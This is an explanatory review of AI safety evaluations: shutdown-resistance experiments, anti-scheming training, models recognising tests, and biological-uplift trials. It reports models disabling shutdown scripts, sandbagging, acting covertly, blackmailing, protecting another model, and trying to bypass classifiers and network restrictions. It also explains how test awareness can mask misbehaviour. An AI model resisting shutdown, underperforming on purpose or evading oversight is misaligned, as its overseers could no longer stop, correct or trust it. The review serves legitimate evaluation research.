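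In the first version, the prompt did not tell the model to allow the shutdown, and o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. The 95% interval for this one scenario is about 70% to 87%. The result shows that o3 would often remove an obstacle to its task, but not that it would disobey an instruction.

Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three of OpenAI's reasoning models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included this instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, whether or not they were given the instruction.

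Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, because a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its task. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts. In each, it told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and in the most forceful it added that this instruction took priority over any other. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs under one of these prompts. Palisade had also made small changes to the set-up that increased resistance, so the 47% is not directly comparable with the first results.

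The largest of those changes moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer priority over the user, so the move should have reduced resistance. Resistance increased instead, and Palisade could not explain why.

### DeepMind's control

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the conflict. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of it.

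| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task | 100% |

The 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. Palisade would have counted only successful interference with the shutdown as non-compliance.

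Gemini's written reasoning supported the idea of a conflict. When it did not comply, it typically wrote that it had to complete its main task or save its progress. It also often wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 89% of the smaller number with one. (How models behave when they recognize a test is a separate problem.)

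The clarified prompt both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The second instruction addressed cases where Gemini had tried to comply by doing nothing, which the strict rule counted as a failure. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't be credited entirely to the priority instruction. Testing each change on its own would have separated their effects.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had adjusted the prompt for Gemini, so it might have worked only for that model. They tried the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, and neither model attempted to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small independent check on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's software and an instruction to allow shutdown. It resisted in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's, which is compatible with a true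 rate of up to about 3%.

### The rates that remained

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the test. Those prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, so the wording explains at least part of the disagreement between the two groups.

Palisade's later paper covered 13 models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction covered unfinished tasks, but in only 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over all others.

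Thorstad, a philosopher, concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the other models' results could even count against widespread resistance. That holds when the instruction to allow shutdown is in the user's message. But BlueDot reports that o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs with the instruction in the system prompt, so Grok 4 was not the only model to resist despite an explicit instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that a developer can't assume a model will allow shutdown just because the system prompt requires it.

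Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's conclusion that removing the ambiguity in the instructions "often does not eliminate" the resistance. This is compatible with DeepMind's 100% result, because DeepMind found one prompt that worked on three models, while Palisade found several reasonable prompts that failed on some models. Palisade's finding is more relevant to a developer who writes a reasonable prompt without testing it.

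Some of the prompts are also hardly ambiguous. A person told to let the computer shut down even if the work is unfinished would have little doubt about what to do. One of the DeepMind researchers answered this objection by comparing the test to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is how to get around the warning. This may well explain Gemini's behaviour, but it means that the model misread the situation despite a clear instruction.

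### Behaviour and motive

The behavioural claim is that some models disabled a shutdown script, sometimes after being told not to prevent the shutdown. Both groups observed models interfering with shutdown or trying to, and BlueDot reproduced this for o4-mini. DeepMind's control limits the claim to certain instructions but does not refute it.

Self-preservation is one explanation of the behaviour, and a drive to finish the task is another. They lead to different predictions:

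| Change to the test | If the model resists to finish its task | If it resists to keep running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown request comes after the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | It stopped in all three models DeepMind tested |
| The shutdown is permanent | Little change | Resistance rises | It rose in Palisade's test and stayed at zero in DeepMind's |

Moving the shutdown to after the task is the better test of motive because it removes one possible reason to resist, which is to finish the task, without adding an instruction to obey. A model with a strong drive to keep running would still have had a reason to interfere, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run.

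The evidence on permanent shutdown is mixed. Palisade warned models that they would "never run again", and resistance increased substantially in every model it tested with this warning. DeepMind's warning had no effect, but DeepMind tested it only with the clarified instructions, which had already reduced resistance to zero. A moderate preference for staying on could have raised resistance under the vaguer instructions without causing any under the clear ones. Palisade thought the models had probably recognized its warning as fiction.

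A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suspected that OpenAI's models acted as if they were still in training, where they earn rewards for solving problems with checkable answers. The commenter therefore rewrote the prompt to award points for allowing the shutdown. Resistance fell to one run in 400 across three models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Adding a warning like Palisade's raised it to only four in 400. This again suggests a drive to complete tasks, though the commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models.

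A Palisade researcher wrote in the discussion of the post that the team mostly did not consider a survival drive a good explanation for the shutdown resistance. DeepMind's researchers accept that a mild preference for staying on could exist, but say this test is too noisy to measure it.

Whether a model resists shutdown to survive or to finish its task matters less for safety than one might expect. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model which avoids shutdown because it would stop its work is doing what safety researchers have long predicted, since staying on is useful for almost any goal. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the source of the goal makes a big difference. If the goal comes from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that overrides it, but such a rule may not override a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next. Both points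 seem right. The experiments provide little evidence of goals that persist across conversations, but an agent that disables its off switch to finish a task is still hard to stop.

### Newer models

Tests on newer models use different set-ups, so they are not direct replications. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of unfinished software tasks and tested how seven models responded. Each model faced six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 records, producing 63,000 responses in total. The researchers gave the models a tool for checking whether a request came from the operator. They had also run a smaller version without the tool on two of the three sets of tasks. The table shows how often each of four models did not comply on Terminal-Bench 2, the set of command-line tasks.

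| Model | With a way to check the request | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Fable 5's 23% non-compliance rate may reflect caution rather than resistance to shutdown, because a stop request without proof of origin might be an attack, which a cautious agent should ignore. The researchers tested this by hiding fake stop requests in files that the models read during a task. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26. A model can therefore have a low non-compliance rate because it obeys stop requests from anyone.

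The check did not remove all non-compliance. The published rates imply that in about 300 of the 63,000 responses, a model confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Some of these cases may come from the scoring, because 18.5% of the non-compliant responses to recorded conversations with developers agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Other responses put the task first. Kimi K3, for instance, received a token budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately and took it as a reason to finish quickly.

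ShutdownMod is a milder test than Palisade's because the models could ignore a request but had no shutdown script to disable. The low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show that OpenAI has eliminated the behaviour seen in o3. Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that a language model controlling a robot also resisted shutdown, in a test closer to the original. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it.

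Fortune (2026) reports an experiment at two University of California campuses in which seven models were given a task whose completion would shut down another AI model. All seven acted to protect that model. This is harder to explain by a drive to finish the task, which would have favoured the shutdown. The models were not protecting themselves either, so "self-preservation" would be the wrong name for this behaviour, whatever caused it.

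### Adding instructions until the behaviour stops

DeepMind's control was a good test of one explanation, but adding instructions until a behaviour stops would be a risky general method of clearing models. Suppose one model has no tendency to avoid shutdown, and another has a strong tendency to avoid it but an even stronger tendency to follow explicit instructions. Both will comply in every run if the prompt says shutdown takes priority, but they may behave very differently for a customer whose prompt doesn't mention shutdown.

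An instruction against one behaviour may also do nothing about others with the same cause. A reader of DeepMind's post made this objection, and one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that clarified instructions are a "sticking plaster" and not a general remedy. The researchers clarified the instructions to find out what caused the behaviour in that one test.

An evaluator who tries many prompts may also find one that shows no resistance by luck. If a model resists in 2% of runs whatever the prompt, it has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts, with 100 runs each, has a 94% chance of finding at least one with no resistance. The evaluator should run the successful prompt again on fresh samples and report how many others failed. DeepMind's 1,000 runs per version and its tests on two other models make luck an unlikely explanation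 for its result. The same caution applies to searching for prompts that make a behaviour appear, and Palisade ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, models and settings.

A rewritten prompt may also change more than the evaluators intend. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), a project that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, includes a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. DeepSeek R1 read in a document that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it can score close to 100%. The prompt could be read as a request for a low score, and two rewrites meant to clarify it reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. One of them reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero.

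The researchers concluded that confusion fully explained the sandbagging. But both rewrites also made the document longer and the consequences less prominent, and one labelled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore. R1 may have understood the request better, or paid less attention to the threat. The companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, acknowledges that it is hard to know what such a change alters. After a reader disputed the conclusion about o3, the researchers wrote in the comments that they regretted stating it so strongly, because they could not see o3's full reasoning.

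A cleaner test would leave the threat as prominent as before and change only the sentence that sounds like a request for a low score. If the sandbagging stopped, confusion would be the likely cause. The evaluators could also keep the confusing sentence and remove the threat. If the model still scored low, it could not have been trying to avoid the consequences.

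## Anti-scheming training and models that recognise a test

After a test shows that a model misbehaves, its developer can try to train the behaviour out. A lower rate of misbehaviour on the next test could mean that the model has stopped misbehaving, or that it has become better at recognising tests and behaves well mainly when it recognises one.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI encountered this problem in their 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also showed more awareness of being tested after the training.

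### Covert actions before and after training

OpenAI's account of the study, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers couldn't observe an agenda in a test, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. For example, an agent might find a failed safety check and purposely leave it out of its report. Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming, since a model might hide a failure just to make its work look finished.

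The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read a set of written rules and reason about them before it acts. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations and to refuse a task it can't do within the rules. The researchers hoped the model would adopt these principles, because punishing bad conduct alone might teach it to avoid detection.

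Other researchers built the tests independently, using different methods, so that they would not resemble the training tasks. The 26 evaluations contained more than 180 environments (simulated situations). The rate for o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, about a thirtyfold reduction, like o3's. Even if each environment counted as a single observation, the standard error of o3's 12.6-point fall would be only about 2.5 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

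### Editing the model's reasoning

To test whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour, the researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Covert actions became more frequent when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and less frequent when they inserted it. This is good evidence that stated awareness affects what the model does. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't would not settle the question, because a model may mention tests mostly in the crudest scenarios, which could produce less misbehaviour for other reasons.

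OpenAI gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and says only that awareness could explain some of the reduction. After training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, about 3% of its earlier level. For awareness alone to explain this drop, the trained model must have recognised the test in at least 97% of the cases where the original model would have acted covertly.

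Test awareness could explain the whole improvement. The scenarios with the strongest temptations are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it does. Still, it seems more likely that the training led to a real improvement and that test awareness makes it look larger than it is.

The researchers could estimate how much of the reduction is real by removing reasoning about tests from both versions of the model. If o3 then acted covertly in 15% of runs before training and 3% after it, the training would have cut covert actions by 80% without the model stating that it was being tested. The headline result is a 97% cut.

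OpenAI also measured deception in conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, such as a false claim to have improved a user's code. The rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction. OpenAI names awareness as one possible reason for the smaller effect. But the two tests differ in both the behaviour they measure and how they measure it, so we can't estimate what awareness contributed from the gap between 55% and 97%. The result shows an improvement on prompts that look like ordinary requests.

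The models' awareness of being tested also rose during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve their abilities and was unrelated to scheming. A developer that does no anti-scheming training can therefore face the same confound when it compares a new model with an older one.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved less than its predecessors but talked more about being tested. In scenarios from Britain's AI Security Institute, it mentioned this unprompted in 16.6% of outputs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When the institute asked the models directly to classify scenarios as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the others. It had apparently become more inclined to think about tests without getting better at recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation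 Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute's later study of sabotage by AI research assistants, draws the same distinction, analysing both models' propensity to tell tests from real use and their ability to do so.

Apollo Research found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. It could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was partly responsible for this result.

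Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but unspoken awareness might still influence the rest. Anthropic therefore intervened on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The difference between the two, v, is a direction that roughly represents "fictional as opposed to real". While the model worked on a test, they subtracted a multiple of v from its activations, h, at every position in the text:

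h′ = h − αv

A larger α means stronger suppression. Anthropic used four such directions and ten features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can label, for example as "fake or suspicious content".

The table shows how often the models took misaligned actions on three sets of tests.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | Sonnet 4.5, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, unchanged |
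|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Anthropic concluded that awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement over older models. The share depends heavily on the test. On the invented scenarios, the most effective direction removed most of Sonnet 4.5's 11-point advantage over Sonnet 4. The remaining difference, 9% versus 11%, is not statistically significant with 100 prompts, so the data show no clear advantage under that direction. On research sabotage, nearly all of the 40-point advantage remained.

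The 9% may be too high because it is the largest of 14 results, and Anthropic had tuned the strength of the suppression to produce visible effects. If every direction had a true rate of 3%, the largest of 14 independent results would typically be about 6%. Sonnet 4 ran without suppression, so if awareness of the test lowered its rate, suppressing awareness in both models would show a larger improvement than the table does.

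Anthropic repeated the experiment on a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training. Suppression raised the snapshot's rates more than it raised the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training brought some improvement that does not depend on awareness of being tested.

### Side effects of suppression

A strong enough disturbance of any kind might make a model misbehave. To check this, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that disturbance alone explains the misbehaviour.

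The control can't rule out that the chosen directions contain more than awareness of being tested. For example, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also help the model recognise a fraudulent invoice, which would be suspicious in a real company too. Anthropic thinks the directions are unlikely to encode ethics directly, because the sentences behind them don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule this out.

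In one run with suppression, the model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about the decision, although the unaltered model normally reasons at length when it misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning. Giving the altered model ordinary tasks and plain ethical questions would help check this. If it did worse on those, some of the increase in misbehaviour would have little to do with whether the model recognised a test.

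In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) saw more obvious damage when they intervened strongly on open-weight models. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, which the researchers excluded.

They also compared what six models represented internally with what the models wrote. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction for "talking to a real user" rather than "talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, this direction ranked a benchmark prompt and a real user's prompt correctly more than 70% of the time. (Benchmark prompts also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the direction may partly detect those differences.) But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The rank correlation between the internal signal and the written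 signs was always below 0.19.

The correlation could not have been high in any case. If 5% of responses contain a sign of awareness, even a signal that ranked all of them first would have a rank correlation of only

√(3 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.38

For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was lower than random directions produced, so the internal signal was little help in predicting which responses would mention a test.

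If that holds for larger models, discarding the runs in which the model says it is being tested is not enough. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in a 2026 set of case studies. It chose transcripts in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, and called that precaution "far from enough".

### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller relative of Sonnet 4.5, because the model showed clear signs of recognising all three. The many test items were variants of these three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the test even when it did not say so. Withholding a reassuring score of zero is better than publishing it without a warning, but publishing it alongside how often the model recognised the test would have told readers more.

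Anthropic tried suppression again on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions, and had limited effects on other tests.

By June, the summaries routinely included a caveat about test awareness. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's test awareness and reasoning about being graded as significant and not always stated.

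Measurements of test awareness do not always agree. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Opus 4.8 had higher stated awareness than other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates awareness, partly because monitors miss reasoning that never appears in the text, but adds that this does not show the model is unsafe.

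### A pilot with 20 paired prompts

Evaluators without access to a model's activations can vary the prompt instead. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, sent models the same requests under three labels, which presented them as part of an internal safety evaluation, as messages from a user in a live interaction, or as standalone requests. The pilot had 20 items, each in two paraphrases. With three labels and seven responses to each prompt, this made 840 responses per model.

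The table shows the results for OLMo-3-Instruct, a small open model.

| Label | Refused | Complied harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live interaction | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The model refused significantly more often under the evaluation label than under the neutral one (p = 0.007). The comparison between the evaluation and live labels matters most for predicting real use, and there the difference in refusals was not significant (p = 0.141). Harmful compliance did differ significantly between those two labels (p = 0.024), but 29 of the 48 harmful responses came from a single item.

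Burnat and Davidson also tested the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, to see whether this training changed the effect of the evaluation label. The interaction term in their regression measures that change. For refusals it was 0.481 on the log-odds scale, so training multiplied the label's effect on the odds of refusal by about 1.6 (e^0.481).

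With responses clustered by item, the standard error was 0.246 and the p-value was 0.050. The researchers then used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the 20 items, and got a p-value of 0.062. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, the adjustment for few clusters described in the section on repeated samples, gives about 0.065.

These results are nearly the same. If training had no effect on how the model responds to the label, an estimate this large would occur by chance about once in 20 pilots according to the first analysis and once in 16 according to the second. A summary that reports only whether a result is significant would still report them differently. The 95% interval from the first analysis runs from almost no change to a factor of 2.6, which describes the evidence better than either p-value.

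The interaction for harmful compliance was less stable, with a p-value of 0.025 in the first analysis and 0.18 in the bootstrap. Burnat and Davidson attribute the discrepancy to a known problem with standard errors for rare events. The interaction had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. A Bayesian analysis gave stronger evidence for both interactions, but it allowed items to differ in their overall rates but not in how much the label affected them, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

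Four other models from three companies refused 7 to 20 points less often under the evaluation label than under the live one. This counts against the assumption that a model always looks safer when it has been told it is being tested. But the contrast between model families mostly disappeared when a second judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the responses. The researchers estimate that they would need 103 items to reliably detect the difference between the evaluation and neutral labels, and 884 to detect the difference in refusals between the evaluation and live labels.

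Even the larger test would not isolate the effect of awareness, because the label "internal safety evaluation" contains the word "safety", which might itself make a model more cautious and so more likely to refuse. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this and plan to test other labels.

### When to discount a good result

The case for discounting good test results is strongest where changing a model's awareness of being tested has changed its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research both raised and lowered the rate of covert actions this way, and Anthropic brought back some misbehaviour that had vanished from Sonnet 4.5. How much to discount a result should depend on the test, since suppressing awareness made a large difference on the invented scenarios and none on financial crimes. Awareness also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since Kimi K3 resorted to blackmail in some runs where it had said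 it was being tested.

A rate measured under suppression is best treated as a pessimistic estimate for the scenario tested, because suppression may remove a protection that the deployed model has. Anthropic suggested in the Opus 4.6 system card that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also happen in real use. Similarly, an employee who receives an odd request for a password may suspect a drill by the security team, and will refuse whether or not it is one.

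thezvi thought that this hypothesis should not be hard to test. One way would be to look at real attempts at misuse that the developer has already detected. If the model raises the possibility of a test about as often there as in similar test scenarios, and refuses as often, its good conduct probably carries over.

Some evidence requires no change to the model. thezvi pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in tests that could easily have passed for real use, and concluded that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for its better results. Anthropic likewise saw no significant difference between Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in evaluations and in pilot use on most of the dimensions it studied.

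Monitoring can extend this comparison to many more real tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. It also reported that, during internal use, monitors caught the model trying to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure excludes any attempts the monitors missed. It also can't replace the rate from a test designed to tempt the model, because most real tasks give a model little reason to misbehave.

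## Biological-uplift trials and results of "no difference"

Monitoring can reveal what a model does by itself, but in a biological attack a person would cause the harm with the model's help. Evaluators therefore want to know the model's uplift, which is what people can do with it that they could not do without it. A model that recites a textbook procedure gives no uplift to someone who can already find the textbook.

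Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly assigning people to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, then comparing how well the two groups do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, sets a stricter standard, counting uplift as real only if the model makes a novice competent at a complex technical task.

### Why question sets do not measure uplift

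AI models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But these tests have no comparison group and nobody using the model, so their scores don't measure how much the model would help a person.

Results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, show how much a model's usefulness depends on the user. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with access to models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have had older models, which would account for some of the gap. But a novice can also ask the wrong question or fail to recognise the right answer among several.

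A similar gap appears in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 1,300 people judged what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement, although the models did well on standard medical tests.

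Uplift can still be large on digital tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of these tasks. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to judge by eye whether an experiment is going well.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups first received four hours of training in using language models.

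Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no help from staff. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The table gives the main comparisons as risk ratios (the model group's success rate divided by the internet group's).

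| Comparison | Planned before unblinding? | Risk ratio | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | Yes | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | Yes | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Yes | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | No | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| One typical task, pooled model | No | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

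The primary result does not show that the models made no difference. Its interval includes both a risk ratio of 1, meaning no effect, and a risk ratio of 2, meaning a doubled success rate. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 1.6% and 17% with the models.

The trial had too few successes to be more precise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

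Because the internet group had five successes, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With two more successes, the model group would have been ahead.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before participants started work, and the full statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They changed some details, such as replacing the planned significance test with one that suits small counts and lowering the threshold for success on one task. Because they made these changes before unblinding, they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

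The researchers can therefore say that they looked for an increase in completions in the way they had said they would, and did not detect one. To claim no meaningful increase, they would have needed an equivalence test like Gringras's. A trial this imprecise would fail that test with any margin below a doubling.

The result for growing cells was also planned, but it is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.025 suggests. It leaves out people who missed more than a few sessions, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. It is also one of several secondary results, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, a simple adjustment, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the four secondary tasks, that would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result would not meet. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction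 would be too strict because each task measures a different skill. That is a fair argument if each task has its own conclusion, but not if a reader selects one task because it showed an effect.

After the trial, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together, starting from a range of plausible effects and updating it with the data. They estimated that access to LLMs makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Assuming a roughly log-normal distribution, the same interval implies a probability of about 13% that LLM access at least doubles the success rate.

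The pooled estimate is probably the best available estimate of the effect, because it uses far more of the data than the count of nine successes does. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar results. But the researchers turned to it after finding that completion rates were low, so it is better suited to planning the next trial than to confirming that AI models help. The estimate for a "typical" task is also based on only five tasks.

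The primary and pooled analyses have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence. The primary ratio is for completing the whole sequence, while the pooled ratio is for a single task. Small gains on single tasks can multiply over a sequence. If a model raises the chance of success from 40% to 50% on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. A model could therefore have a large effect on a project with many steps even if a large effect on the average task has been ruled out.

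The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. The researchers were more cautious in their own analysis, estimating a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

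### Bad advice or missing skills

Whether newer models would do better depends partly on why the effect was small. One possibility is that text cannot teach hands-on skills, which would fit with both groups rating YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models were frequently wrong, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

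Bad advice is the easier problem for developers to fix, and Rodriguez and colleagues show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The trial's result may therefore be out of date for current models. It is unclear how far out of date, because the older models also scored high on tests, and those scores did not lead to success in the laboratory.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but this comparison was not randomized, and struggling participants may have asked the models for more help.

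Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. It tested novices, and people with some university training in biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### The dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported an earlier null result, which led to an argument about statistics. In the study, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered five written research questions. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

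Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction for multiple comparisons was inappropriate. The correction guards against researchers running many tests and reporting whichever one succeeds. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that a single test of it needs no correction.

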